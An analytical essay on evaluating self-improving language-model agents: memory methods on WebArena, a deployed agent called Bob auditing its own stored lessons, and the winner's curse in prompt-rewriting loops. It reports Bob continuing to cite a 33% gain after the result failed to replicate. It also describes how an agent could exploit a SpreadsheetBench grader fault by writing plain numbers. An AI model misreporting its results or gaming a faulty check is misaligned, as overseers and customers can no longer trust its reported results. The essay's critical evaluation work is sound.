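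In the shuffled orders on WebArena, ReasoningBank averaged 4.5 points below the no-memory agent, or about 37 fewer tasks solved, and Agent Workflow Memory lost more than 5 points. On VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory lost about 2 points, but ReasoningBank stayed slightly above the no-memory agent in both shuffles. So the loss depends on the benchmark as well as the method.

### A gain of 1.5 points

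In the default order on WebArena, ReasoningBank beat the no-memory agent by 1.5 points, or about 12 tasks. A t-test gave p = 0.23, so if the memory had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur in about 23% of such experiments. After three more runs of each agent, the gain was 1.4 points and p was 0.07.

Neither test rules out a real gain. The six-run result implies that the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. With that much noise, comparing three runs of each agent would detect a true gain of 1.5 points only about one time in five. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 11 runs of each agent, which would cost about $550 at about $25 per WebArena run. The 4.5-point loss in the shuffled orders is several times what this noise would explain.

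The average also hides gains on some websites and losses on others. In the first three runs, ReasoningBank raised success on the shopping tasks from 45.8% to 52.8% but lowered it on the map tasks from 53.2% to 48.6%. With six runs, some sites still had statistically significant gains and others had significant losses. A developer who tested the method only on a shopping site would probably recommend it and miss the losses on other sites.

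### Does memory make the results noisier?

The three benchmarks contain 12 groups of tasks, such as WebArena's map tasks, so the two methods give 24 comparisons with the no-memory agent. The standard deviation of the three runs was higher with memory in 17 of these comparisons, and more than 50% higher in 11. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank.

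But a standard deviation from three runs is a rough estimate. If memory had no effect on the spread, an increase of 50% or more would appear in about 31% of comparisons, or about seven of the 24. The largest increases, 600% and 429%, come from SCUBA's administration tasks, where the runs without memory differed by only one task out of 158.

That agreement was mostly luck. If an agent passes a task with probability p, the chance of mixed results over three runs is 3p(1 − p), which is three times the variance of a single result. About 25% of the administration tasks had mixed results, so the standard deviation of the success rate should have been about 2 points, but it was 0.3. With memory, the standard deviation was 2.1 points for one method and 1.6 for the other, about what chance alone would produce.

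The same calculation for all 12 groups suggests that the variance between runs was about 15% above the expected level with Agent Workflow Memory and about 50% above it with ReasoningBank. ReasoningBank probably did add noise, though less than the comparison with the no-memory runs implies. The six-run test on WebArena supports this, as ReasoningBank had the larger standard deviation in five of six groups. The evidence is weaker with other models. ReasoningBank increased the standard deviation in 7 of 12 cases with GPT-OSS-120B and in 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

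Even if memory adds no noise, a single run is not a reliable measure of a method's value. Over six runs, ReasoningBank's best and worst results on the shopping tasks were 8 points apart. A researcher who happened to get the best run could in good faith report a large gain.

### How early luck spreads

An agent without memory starts each task afresh, but a single bad lesson can make an agent with memory fail several later tasks. Another run of the same agent may never produce that lesson, because a language model's output is partly random and websites don't always respond the same way.

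Even a slight tendency for results to rise and fall together can add a lot of noise, and the effect grows with the number of results. An average correlation of ρ among n tasks multiplies the variance of the overall success rate by 1 + (n − 1) × ρ. For the 180 GitLab tasks, a correlation of 0.01 multiplies the variance by 2.79, which raises the standard deviation by 67%, close to the 69% increase measured there with ReasoningBank. Researchers usually calculate the margin of error as if tasks were independent, so it can be too narrow for an agent with a memory. To measure the real spread, they have to repeat the whole run, starting each time with an empty memory.

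One lesson from the map tasks shows how this can happen. The agent had to find out whether someone could drive from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour. The directions page didn't give a route, so the agent took the two locations' coordinates from the page's URL and used the Haversine formula to calculate the shortest distance between them over the Earth's surface. It multiplied the result by 1.3 to allow for bends in the road, estimated a driving time and answered yes. The benchmark required only the word "yes", so the agent passed.

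The model then wrote a lesson that recommended this method as "a robust routing fallback". One success on a yes/no question is very weak evidence for that, since an agent that guessed would often pass. A rough estimate is also likely to fail when a task asks for an exact distance or travel time. Ye and colleagues found that the method entered the memory at different points in different runs, and that the earlier it did, the more often the agent later retrieved and used it. They suggest this added to the variation between runs, but they didn't remove the lesson and rerun the tasks to check.

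The Haversine lesson also shows a limit of true rewards. A true reward indicates whether the answer was right, but a model still has to work out which of the agent's steps led to that result.

### Easy tasks first

Lessons that enter the memory earlier can affect more tasks, so the order of tasks matters. On WebArena, the no-memory agent passed about 75% of the tasks at the start of the default order and fewer than 40% after about the first 150. Ye and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's builders began with simple tasks and moved on to harder ones. An agent that follows this order can build its memory from reliable successes before it reaches the difficult tasks. Customers are unlikely to send their easy requests first.

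When the tasks are shuffled, the agent gets hard and ambiguous ones early, so ReasoningBank collects more advice from failures near the start of a run. But this can't fully explain the loss, because Agent Workflow Memory doesn't use failures and lost slightly more in the shuffled orders. Running the tasks from hardest to easiest would test the effect of difficulty more directly than shuffling them randomly.

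The experiment also lacks runs of the no-memory agent in the shuffled orders. Order shouldn't matter to an agent without memory if every task starts from an identical website. But some WebArena tasks change the site, for example by adding a post to a forum, and a change left over from one task could affect another. I doubt this explains a loss of 4.5 points, but running the no-memory agent in the same orders would have settled the question.

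### Plausible advice for the wrong setting

To find out what was going wrong, Ye and colleagues read some of ReasoningBank's stored lessons. Many gave sensible advice that the agent couldn't follow. The agent could only use a web browser, but the model that wrote the memory lacked this information and often recommended calling an API. The agent retrieved lessons like these increasingly often as the runs went on. Other lessons advised asking the user for confirmation, which is good practice with a real customer, but there was no user to reply, so the agent might wait until its time ran out.

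Other bad lessons came from unclear tasks. One request read "I have jaw bruxism problem, show me something that could alleviate the problem." The benchmark's designers wanted the agent to find a mouth guard on a shopping site. The agent gave general medical advice without opening any product pages, and failed. The model's lesson was to ask for more details about a patient before giving medical guidance. Neither the request nor the failure verdict showed that the agent should have been shopping.

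The official scores were sometimes wrong too. In one task, the agent had to find how much a customer had spent on a certain day, and the right answer was zero. The agent answered "$0.00", but the scoring program accepted only "0" and marked the answer as a failure. The model then wrote a lesson about looking for missing orders in other accounts. So the experiment rules out wrong self-grades as the cause of the losses, but wrong official scores could still have contributed.

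Faulty tasks may be common among those that agents fail most often. In *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, Hu (2026) used an automated process to audit 74 frequently failed tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of jobs that involve software tools. The audit found problems with the benchmark itself in all 74 tasks, but good evidence of a mistake by the agent in only 35. Hu chose the tasks because agents kept failing them, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of the benchmark. But a method that learns from failures would draw much of its advice from these tasks.

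### Giving the writer more information

If lessons are bad because the model that writes them lacks information, supplying that information should help. Ye and colleagues tested this with ReasoningBank in three ways. They showed the model how the benchmark had scored the task, reported which clicks and text entries had failed, and rewrote the instructions to favour advice about navigating the site and prohibit advice about APIs or user confirmation. The agent never saw the scoring rules during a task.

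Each addition helped a little. All three together raised success in the first shuffled order from 49.8% to 52.7%. In the second, they raised it by 1.1 points, which could be noise. The paper reports that together they recovered 31% of the loss, apparently measured from ReasoningBank's score in the default order. If the loss is measured from the no-memory score, they recovered about 44%, or 2.0 of the 4.5 points. In both shuffled orders, the agent still did worse than with no memory.

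The scoring rules may have helped both by clarifying what a task required and, less usefully, by revealing part of the answer. They contain details such as the name of a product that the agent should have listed, and WebArena reuses the same templates for many tasks, so a lesson could pass those details on. An agent at work won't usually have a scoring rule to learn from, but a list of the actions it can and can't take is easy to provide.

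### A stronger agent and other models

The no-memory agent in this study outperformed the original papers' agents with memory. It passed 55.3% of the 684 WebArena tasks, compared with the 53.9% that Ouyang and colleagues reported for ReasoningBank with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same tasks. A stronger agent makes fewer mistakes that memory could prevent, and general lessons may contain little that is new to it. The results therefore don't show that the original gains were false. People reach about 78% on WebArena, so the agent could still have improved.

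In smaller tests with other models, ReasoningBank's results on WebArena were:

| Model | No memory | Default order | First shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.6% | 40.5% | 37.0% |

All three models scored lower in the shuffled order than in the default one. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's shuffled score was only a point below its no-memory score, a gap that could be due to chance. So the evidence that order matters is stronger than the evidence that memory in a random order is worse than no memory.

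Ye and colleagues also tried a more flexible system, in which a second agent edits a set of memory files after each task. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of office jobs, average success fell from 24.5% to 22.3% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 30.5% to 29.7% with GPT-5.4-mini. On SCUBA, Synapse, a method that shows the agent past trajectories as examples, had the highest pass rate at 33.2%, compared with 31.1% for ReasoningBank and 29.7% with no memory. This is consistent with the Anti-Persistence experiments, which also favoured keeping trajectories, although Synapse's lead over ReasoningBank is only about six tasks.

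### What a report of improvement should contain

Few researchers repeat the whole learning process. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examines 114 studies of self-improving AI, including 90 that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of those 90, 60% reported results on tasks that were not used to select changes, but only 22% tested the results of two or more complete reruns. In a random sample that a person coded independently, the shares were lower, at 45% and 14%. The audit covers both methods that retrain models and methods that write memories, so the shares for memory methods alone could differ.

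Testing a finished agent several times doesn't show how reliably the process that produced it works. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) includes ten evaluations of one fixed harness on the same 20 games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games. The original score was 53.56, about 5 points above the average of the ten. All ten scores were far above the harness's starting score of 20.38, so the improvement wasn't measurement noise. But the ten evaluations don't show whether a second attempt at building a harness would have gone as well.

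For a memory method, a credible report of improvement should contain:

- several complete runs that each start with an empty memory, with every run's score as well as the average
- as many runs of the same agent without memory, with a similar budget for computation
- at least one shuffled task order, with and without memory
- results on held-out tasks, from a grader that doesn't share the errors of the one used during learning
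- a sample of the stored lessons, checked against the jobs that produced them and the benchmark's scoring rules

The last item matters because a lesson can raise a score by exploiting a fault in the scoring. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a released evaluation for SpreadsheetBench, a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks, read formula cells without recalculating them, so every formula scored as empty. An agent could gain points by learning to write plain numbers instead of formulas. The gain might well appear in every rerun and on held-out tasks, but a customer who needed a working spreadsheet would be worse off.

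Stronger claims need more evidence. When researchers claim that their method of producing improvements has itself improved, Chen and colleagues want them to apply the earlier and later versions to the same starting system with the same budget. Only 4 of the 26 studies that made this claim did so. To show that an agent keeps getting better as it works, researchers need to test its memory at several stages on one fixed set of tasks. The success rate over a stream of jobs isn't enough, because the jobs may be getting easier or harder. An agent with a useful memory could appear to be getting worse in WebArena's default order.

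## A deployed agent that checked its own rules

A benchmark can run the same tasks with and without a memory, but an agent at work can't repeat last week without one of its lessons to see what would have changed. Bob, an autonomous agent, has tried to measure the effects of its lessons anyway. It is built on gptme, an open-source program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. Bob runs about 50 sessions a day, each of them one job, such as fixing a bug or answering comments on a proposed code change. It writes about its measurements on a blog, and several of the posts contradict earlier ones.

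The posts are self-reported and unreviewed, and their figures don't always agree, so they deserve less trust than a published experiment. But they document an agent that stored false rules about its own work, acted on them, and then published the checks that showed the rules were false. Controlled experiments rarely include such a case.

### A predictor that ranked the best model second worst

To help decide which model to use and what to work on, Bob built a predictor of session grades. It started from a baseline grade and added or subtracted a fixed amount for each of several factors, including the model, the category of work, the weekday, and how the previous session had gone. Bob set these amounts using 571 graded sessions. In April 2026 it compared them with the averages from 1,296 sessions over the latest 12 days, as Bob (2026), in *When Your Quality Predictor Is Confidently Wrong*,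 reports:

| Factor | Predictor's adjustment | Difference found in the check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | −0.026 (second-worst model) | +0.164 (best model) |
| Content, such as blog posts | −0.116 (worst category) | +0.182 (second-best category) |
| Thursday | +0.29 | +0.053 |

The predictor had been steering work away from the model with the highest grades.

The post attributes the false rules to small samples, because dividing 571 sessions by model, category, weekday, time of day and momentum (how the last session went) leaves most groups with 10 to 30 sessions. That explains one of the false rules well. Bob had stored the advice that Opus "amplifies positive momentum 1.8x", a claim that requires dividing the sessions by both model and momentum. Five models and four levels of momentum make 20 groups, with an average of 29 sessions each. In the check, momentum made almost no difference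 to Opus.

Small groups explain the errors in the table less well. The predictor adds up separate amounts, so each amount needs the sessions divided by only one factor, which leaves an average of 114 sessions per model, 52 per category and 82 per weekday. The test statistics in another of Bob's posts, *When Helpful Lessons Look Harmful*, imply that grades in a set of 577 sessions had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.25. With that spread, 82 Thursday sessions and 489 others, the standard error of the difference would be at most 0.03, so a Thursday effect of 0.29 is nearly ten standard errors from zero. Opus moved by 0.19, which would be nearly four standard errors even if it had run only 30 of the 571 sessions. Differences that large are very unlikely to arise by chance if the sessions are independent.

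Sessions on the same day aren't independent, though, because they may share a queue of tasks, an outage or a week's project. At 50 sessions a day, 571 sessions would take less than two weeks, so all the Thursday data could come from one or two Thursdays. A single productive day would then look like a rule about Thursdays. The sample covered too few days, and collecting more sessions per day wouldn't have helped. The check also covered too few days. Its 12 days include each weekday only once or twice, so it can't support the post's conclusion that weekdays barely matter.

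The grading may also have changed. Bob's old advice gave Monday's average grade as 0.136. Eleven days after the check, *How Bob's Lessons Self-Correct* (Bob, 2026) reported an average of 0.501 over 2,058 sessions and mentioned that a recent switch to different graders had noticeably shifted the scores. A new grading method can change which models and categories look best, as well as the average. The mix of sessions may have differed too. The check covered 108 sessions a day, about twice Bob's usual number, so it may have included kinds of work missing from the original data.

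Later data support the new ranking of Opus. *Confounded Experiments in Agent Evaluation* (Bob, 2026) reports that sessions in the coding program Claude Code averaged 0.650 with Opus (1,249 sessions) and 0.555 with Claude Sonnet (738 sessions). So avoiding Opus would have been a mistake by May, but it's unclear whether it was one when Bob built the predictor.

Bob could find out by splitting the original sessions in half by day, setting the amounts on one half and testing them on the other. If the amounts failed there too, the original patterns were noise. If they held up there and failed only on the later sessions, something had changed between the two sets. Instead, Bob reset all the amounts using the larger dataset and added an option to compare them with current data. The predictor is now fitted to the 1,296 sessions, so only newer sessions can test it.

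### Nine passes against six

In the same week, Bob tested its lessons on short coding scenarios that it could repeat, such as resolving a conflict between two versions of a file. Claude Haiku 4.5 did each scenario once with Bob's lessons and once without them, and programs checked the results.

On the morning of 7 April, the model passed seven of eight scenarios in both conditions. Bob (2026), in *Do Behavioral Lessons Actually Help?*, also describes a run with 124 of its own lessons loaded. The conditions again tied at seven, but a different scenario failed in each. Bob takes that difference as a sign that the lessons had an effect, although with one attempt per scenario it could easily be chance.

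By the evening Bob had added a ninth scenario and loaded more than 130 lessons. The model passed all nine scenarios with the lessons and six without them. *Scale Matters* (2026) credits the lessons with a 33-point gain. It says the morning's result was different because five general lessons had done nothing, while 130 specific ones gave the model new information. The post doesn't mention the morning run with 124 lessons, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The three scenarios that failed without lessons had taken 22 to 32 seconds, compared with 41 to 83 seconds with lessons, and the post infers that the lessons made the model work more carefully. It warns that all of this rests on one run per condition.

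Bob ran two more trials the next day. In the first, the model passed eight scenarios in each condition, and in the second it passed seven in each. In *When the Breakthrough Doesn't Replicate*, Bob (2026) concluded that the gain probably wasn't real, or was at least less clear than Bob had claimed. The three scenarios behind the gain had given inconsistent results before, and the post describes all three flipping together as "entirely consistent with 50-50 non-determinism per scenario".

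That explanation requires an unlikely result. All three coin-flip scenarios must pass with the lessons and fail without them, which has a probability of (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. The probability rises to about 5% if Bob had three trials in which to see this result, and a little further if the other experiments that week also count as chances. The explanation does fit the average score. If six scenarios always pass and three are coin flips, the average should be 7.5, and the six scores from the three trials average exactly 7.5.

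A real but smaller effect fits the scores about as well as no effect. If the lessons raise the pass rate on those three scenarios from 50% to 75%, the first trial's result has about a 5% chance, but a tie at seven becomes less likely. Over all three trials, the observed scores are only 1.4 times as likely with this effect as with none. Together, the trials had 24 passes out of 27 with lessons and 21 out of 27 without, a gain of 11 percentage points with a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

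Bob recommended at least ten trials. Ten would take about three hours, which is little time compared with a year spent writing lessons. If only those three scenarios vary, ten trials would detect an average gain of one scenario about four times in five.

Three days after the failed replication, Bob (2026) still cited the original number in *The Six Components Every Coding Agent Needs*. He described the effect as close to zero by the fifth trial, but later in the post he wrote that "130 lessons together add 33%" and treated the experiment as proof that the feedback loop works.

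A larger comparison in May tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 32 scenarios. *The 3% Problem* (Bob, 2026) reports that the model passed 30 with the lessons and 29 without them. Two scenarios passed only with the lessons, and one passed only without them. This is no evidence of a benefit, because three changed results can't split more evenly than two to one. The post, however, counts it as a small piece of evidence that the lessons work.

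The effect on timing also reversed. With lessons, the model resolved a merge conflict in 69 seconds, whereas it had failed after 133 seconds without them. The post presents the speed as a benefit, but in April Bob had presented slower runs as the benefit. Both explanations came after the results, and neither predicted whether the next runs would be faster or slower.

Bob did avoid one mistake in May. It considered building a system to hide lessons in scenarios where they seemed to hurt, but decided that one scenario was too little evidence. If the same scenario fails with lessons in at least three consecutive runs, Bob will narrow the keywords that trigger the responsible lesson.

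### Why a helpful lesson can look harmful

Bob has far more data from its ordinary work than from these scenarios, but that data doesn't provide a fair comparison. A lesson enters Bob's prompt when certain keywords appear, so the sessions that include it already differ from the rest. A lesson on merge conflicts appears mainly when there is a merge conflict, and those sessions are hard with or without the lesson.

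This is confounding: a third factor, here the kind of session, affects both whether the lesson appears and how well the session goes. In the following invented example, a lesson adds ten points to the success rate in both kinds of session:

| Kind of session | Success with the lesson | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Merge conflict | 36 of 90 (40%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Ordinary | 8 of 10 (80%) | 203 of 290 (70%) |
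| All | 44 of 100 (44%) | 206 of 300 (69%) |

Overall, the lesson seems to lower success by 25 points, because 90% of the sessions that include it are hard ones.

Bob's own records contain many results like this. Bob compares the average grade of sessions that included a lesson with the average of those that didn't. It calls this leave-one-out analysis, though it never removes a lesson. *Why Your Recovery Lessons Look Harmful* (Bob, 2026) reports that sessions with the lesson on merge conflicts scored 0.203 lower than the others. One of that lesson's triggers is "CONFLICT marker in file", which appears only after the trouble has begun. *When Helpful Lessons Look Harmful* reports that the method flagged 16 lessons as harmful across 577 sessions, and attributes nearly all of these flags to confounding.

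The grades add to the problem. Bob's monitoring sessions check for new messages and failed tests. According to *818 Sessions Penalized for Doing Nothing Wrong*, a monitoring session that correctly found nothing to do received a grade of 0.25, the same as a session that tried to produce something and failed. Any lesson that appeared mostly in monitoring sessions would look bad even if its advice was good.

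One remedy is to compare sessions only within the same category of work. In *Do Your Agent's Lessons Actually Help?*, doing so reduced the apparent harm by 30% to 60%. But a category such as "code" still contains both easy and hard sessions, and a lesson triggered by an error message will appear mostly in the hard ones.

Confounding can also make a useless lesson look good. In mid-March, *Leave-One-Out Analysis* (Bob, 2026) ranked a lesson about finding useful work when tasks are blocked as the most helpful. Sessions averaged 0.352 with it and 0.098 without it, and the top lessons reportedly stayed on top when compared within categories. Two weeks later, with 1,353 sessions, the lesson still looked good in the plain comparison (0.453 against 0.342), but within categories the difference was −0.021. *Teaching an AI to Improve Its Own Instructions* (Bob, 2026) concludes that the lesson had been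 present in productive sessions without making them productive.

Another favourite was a lesson on formatting commit messages, the notes that accompany saved changes to code. Its effect was about zero in Bob (2026), *Which Agent Lessons Actually Work?* Three days later, in *Which Lessons Actually Help AI Agents?*, Bob (2026) reported effects between 0.13 and 0.30 in three successive periods, and suggested that writing clear commit messages encourages structured thinking. A simpler explanation is that the phrase "commit message" triggers the lesson and Bob's grades reward commits. A session that has got far enough to save its work would therefore tend to score well even if the lesson were blank.

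By 20 April, the analysis listed 31 lessons as significantly helpful and none as genuinely harmful. Bob took this to mean that the method was getting better at telling bad advice from difficult work. If all 144 lessons with enough data were useless, chance alone would make only three or four look significantly helpful, so most of the 31 need another explanation, which could be real benefit or confounding. Bob investigated confounding thoroughly when a lesson looked harmful, and lessons that look helpful need the same scrutiny.

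The same error affected Bob's choice of software. Sessions averaged 0.615 in Claude Code and 0.553 in gptme, so Bob's system began sending most work to Claude Code. But Claude Code often ran Opus, while gptme mostly ran cheaper models. With Sonnet in both, gptme scored higher, at 0.588 against 0.555. Nobody assigned the sessions at random, so even this comparison could reflect different kinds of work. The post says Claude Code used Opus for almost 35% of its sessions, but the post's table implies 63%.

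### Withholding lessons at random

Random withholding removes this kind of confounding. When a lesson's keywords match, the system randomly decides whether to include the lesson in the prompt and records the decision. The comparison is then between matching sessions that received the lesson and matching sessions that didn't. Both groups contain merge conflicts, easy days and badly described tasks in about the same proportions, because chance alone determined which sessions received the lesson.

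In mid-March, Bob planned to withhold 10% of matched lessons in this way. At the end of the month, Bob still described random withholding as a future change and called it the only approach that would make its comparisons causally valid.

A test like this can take weeks or months. Suppose a lesson matches 10% of sessions, or about five a day, and grades have a standard deviation of 0.25. To detect a true effect of 0.1 four times out of five, the system would need about 540 matching sessions if it withheld the lesson 10% of the time, which would take more than three months. If it withheld the lesson half the time, it would need about 200 sessions, or six weeks. Withholding it less often limits the harm if the lesson is good, but the models or the grader may change before the longer test ends.

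Randomised tests of all 133 lessons could run at the same time. Bob considered such tests impractical because each lesson would take months, but a typical session matches 5 to 15 lessons, and a separate random draw for each would let one session contribute to all of those tests. If all 133 lessons were useless, about six or seven would still pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, so the best results would need a second test on new sessions. I'd also leave out of the tests any lesson that prevents serious damage, such as a rule against deleting customer data, because a measurement isn't worth that risk.

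Random assignment also works only if the system follows it. In March, Bob randomly gave some sessions about 50,000 tokens of background material and others more than 200,000, to see whether extra context helped. *When More Context Makes You Worse* (Bob, 2026) reports that the sessions with more context at first appeared to score 0.080 higher. However, a bug had put 20 sessions that used a different, lower-scoring model in the group with less context. Among the properly assigned sessions, the averages were 0.641 with more context and 0.646 with less, which is no evidence of a gain. The test could not rule out a modest gain, though, because only 27 sessions had less context. If grades varied as much as in Bob's lesson data, the margin of error was about 0.1 either way.

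### The tool that gets no second chance

An agent can also reach a false conclusion by stopping too soon. Suppose it tries a new tool three times and drops it if at least two attempts fail. If the tool is a good one that works 70% of the time, the agent will still drop it in about 22% of cases (18.9% with exactly two failures and 2.7% with three). It then collects no more results that could correct the mistake.

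Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. An agent keeps using a poor tool that starts well long enough to discover its true success rate, but it drops a good tool that starts badly and never learns that the tool is good.

This biases the record as a whole. If many tools that each work 70% of the time are tested under the same rule, 78% will survive, and their recorded success rates will eventually approach 70%. The rest will stay at one success or none in three tries, averaging 29%. The recorded rates across all the tools will then average about 61%, and using the surviving tools for longer won't bring that average up to 70%.

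The false belief about an API in Du's survey persists for the same reason, but that agent starts with a wrong conclusion. Here each result is accurate and the grading is perfect, and the error comes from using the results to decide when to stop.

Bob uses Thompson sampling, which can prevent this. For each lesson, the system keeps two numbers, α and β, which both start at 1. A good session raises α for every lesson in the prompt, and a bad one raises β. These numbers define a beta distribution, a curve over the lesson's possible success rates. The curve's average is α/(α + β), and it narrows as evidence accumulates. To choose lessons, the system draws one random value from each matching lesson's curve and includes the lessons with the highest values.

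A lesson or tool with little evidence has a wide curve, so it sometimes wins the draw despite a poor record. After one success and two failures, the tool has α = 2 and β = 3, and it would beat a rival known to work 60% of the time in about 18% of draws. After three failures and no successes, it would win only about 2.6% of the time, so the agent could still discover its mistake, but slowly.

Bob's system hasn't always kept that protection. *Thompson Sampling for Agent Learning* (2026) explains the random draw, but the code it shows for ranking matched lessons uses the average of each curve instead. Without the draw, a lesson with an unlucky start keeps its low score until it gets another trial. *Thompson Sampling for Agent Session Management* describes a version with the draw and says the system never permanently excludes a lesson. But the system also archives lessons that consistently do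 badly, and an archived lesson gets no new trials unless Bob restores it.

Thompson sampling doesn't remove confounding either. Every lesson in a session shares the credit or blame, so the lesson on merge conflicts will get low grades from hard sessions, and the system will learn to leave it out. If hard sessions then go worse, the data won't show why. Bob suggests giving such lessons a minimum chance of inclusion.

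A minimum would also make the data more useful for measurement. If the system records each lesson's chance of inclusion, an analyst can weight the results to correct for the uneven selection. A session that included a lesson with a 20% chance counts five times, because it also represents four similar sessions that left the lesson out by chance. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) addresses this kind of problem for recommendation systems and chatbots, which also choose partly at random what to show. The weighting fails when the chance of inclusion is zero, and the results are very noisy when it is close to zero.

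Bob also used a separate set of curves to choose between combinations of software and model. After each session, the system shrank the evidence for every combination by 1%, so that recent work would count for more. In Bob (2026), *The bandit that forgot every reward*, one combination had run 261 sessions, but its values had fallen back to α = 1.26 and β = 1.15. Apart from the starting values, that is less evidence than a single session provides. This happened because the system had applied the reduction 4,290 times, mostly after sessions with other combinations.

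Bob changed the system so that only the combination in use loses old evidence. This stops a well-tested option from looking untried, but it also means that an unlucky record doesn't fade while an option is unused. Whether that option is tried again then depends on the random draw and on a rule that forces occasional trials of options with little evidence.

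## Instructions kept because they scored better on a small set

Bob couldn't repeat its work to check its lessons. A developer with a fixed set of test tasks can try each change on those tasks and keep it if the score goes up. This method is called greedy acceptance, and many systems that rewrite their own prompts, memories or code use some form of it. On a small set, the highest-scoring change usually scores well partly by luck, so the logged scores overstate the system's progress.

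*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the size of this error. In the experiments, a language model started with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, it read the current instruction and four examples it got wrong, then wrote four new versions. Hu and Tang scored all four on the same selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher. They also measured accuracy on 600 held-out items.

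The three tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). Most runs used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

### Why the best of four looks too good

Suppose the true effects of the four rewrites have a standard deviation of s, and each item adds noise with variance v to a rewrite's score. Over n items, the variance of the noise is v/n. The measured effects therefore vary more than the true ones, with a standard deviation of

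σ = √(s² + v/n)

If the effects and the noise both follow normal distributions, the highest measured effect among four rewrites is about 1.03σ above their average, where σ is the standard deviation of the measured effects.

Only part of that lead is real. True differences account for a share s²/σ² of the variance in the measured effects, and on average they account for the same share of the winner's lead. The rest is luck:

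overstatement = 1.03 × σ × (1 − s²/σ²) = 1.03 × (v/n) / √(s² + v/n)

The incumbent may also have scored above or below its true average on these items by chance, which shifts the measured gains of all four rewrites by the same amount. Across fresh selection sets, this shift averages zero.

For example, suppose the true spread is 3 points and the noise variance is 0.08 per item. Two equally good rewrites would have that much noise if exactly one of them was right on 16% of items.

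| Items in the selection set | Winner's measured lead | Winner's real lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.9 points | 1.2 points | 6.7 points |
| 64 | 4.8 points | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 256 | 3.6 points | 2.7 points | 0.9 points |

Scoring on more items reduces the overstatement and helps the loop choose a better rewrite. Trying more rewrites helps less. Increasing the rewrites from four to 16, still on 16 items, raises the winner's real lead from 1.2 to 2.1 points, but it also raises the overstatement from 6.7 to 11.5 points.

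The formula describes the best rewrite whether or not the loop keeps it. Greedy acceptance keeps only rewrites that score higher than the incumbent, which makes the error larger when most rewrites are actually worse. Suppose a rewrite is 7 points worse than the incumbent and the noise has a standard deviation of 7 points. It will still score higher about 16% of the time, and in those cases its measured gain will be about 11 points too high on average.

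### Most later rewrites did harm

In some runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite, including those the loop rejected, on the held-out items. On TREC, at least three quarters of the first-round rewrites beat the one-sentence instruction, although each figure comes from only four or eight rewrites. After the first round, between 4% and 39% of rewrites beat the current instruction, depending on the model and task. Their average effect was negative in every setting, from −0.2 to −13.5 points. Using a 14-billion-parameter model to write the instructions made little difference.

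The one-sentence starting instructions were easy to improve on, at least for TREC. With them, the 1.5B model answered only 10.5% of the questions correctly, and the 7B model 37.2%. A hand-written instruction that defined all 50 types raised the 7B model to 54.5%, nearly as large a gain as the model got from rewriting its own instruction. Rewriting an instruction that already contains useful definitions and examples is riskier, because the rewrite may lose them.

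In the same runs, the winner's real lead was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead when the set had 16 items. The formula predicted this share with an average error of about 6 percentage points across set sizes, but its inputs came from the data it was predicting.

A stricter check predicted the overstatement using the spread and average effect of the rewrites from earlier pilot runs. With 16-item sets, the loops kept 21 first-round changes, whose scores overstated the gain by 9.1 points on average. The prediction, adjusted for greedy acceptance, was 9.0. These averages match closely because errors in opposite directions cancel out. For the 1.5B model, the observed overstatement was 1.9 points on TREC, compared with a predicted 5.9, and 12.9 on Banking77, compared with a predicted 7.0. Each of those observed averages covers only four to six changes. The formula therefore gives a reasonable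 estimate of the usual error, but a developer can't use it to correct a single result.

### What the pre-registered runs confirmed

Hu and Tang then wrote down five hypotheses and ran a larger study with new held-out items. They took the examples of mistakes from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. Each average below comes from eight runs with greedy acceptance. Inflation is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy.

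| Model and task | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 64 items | Inflation, 256 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The predicted drop in this gap was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance in the fourth, Banking77 (p = 0.058).

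The other four hypotheses had less support. Hu and Tang expected a larger selection set to produce better instructions, but this held only on TREC. On GSM8K, the difference of 1.6 points was smaller than its standard error. They also expected loops with 16 items to lower held-out accuracy on Banking77, because three earlier runs had lost 5.4 points on average. The eight new runs lost 0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The last two hypotheses, that stricter rules for keeping changes would beat greedy acceptance, also failed.

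On Banking77, with 16 items, the selection-set score rose by 12.5 points on average, but the instructions worked no better on the task. A log of selection-set scores can therefore be misleading.

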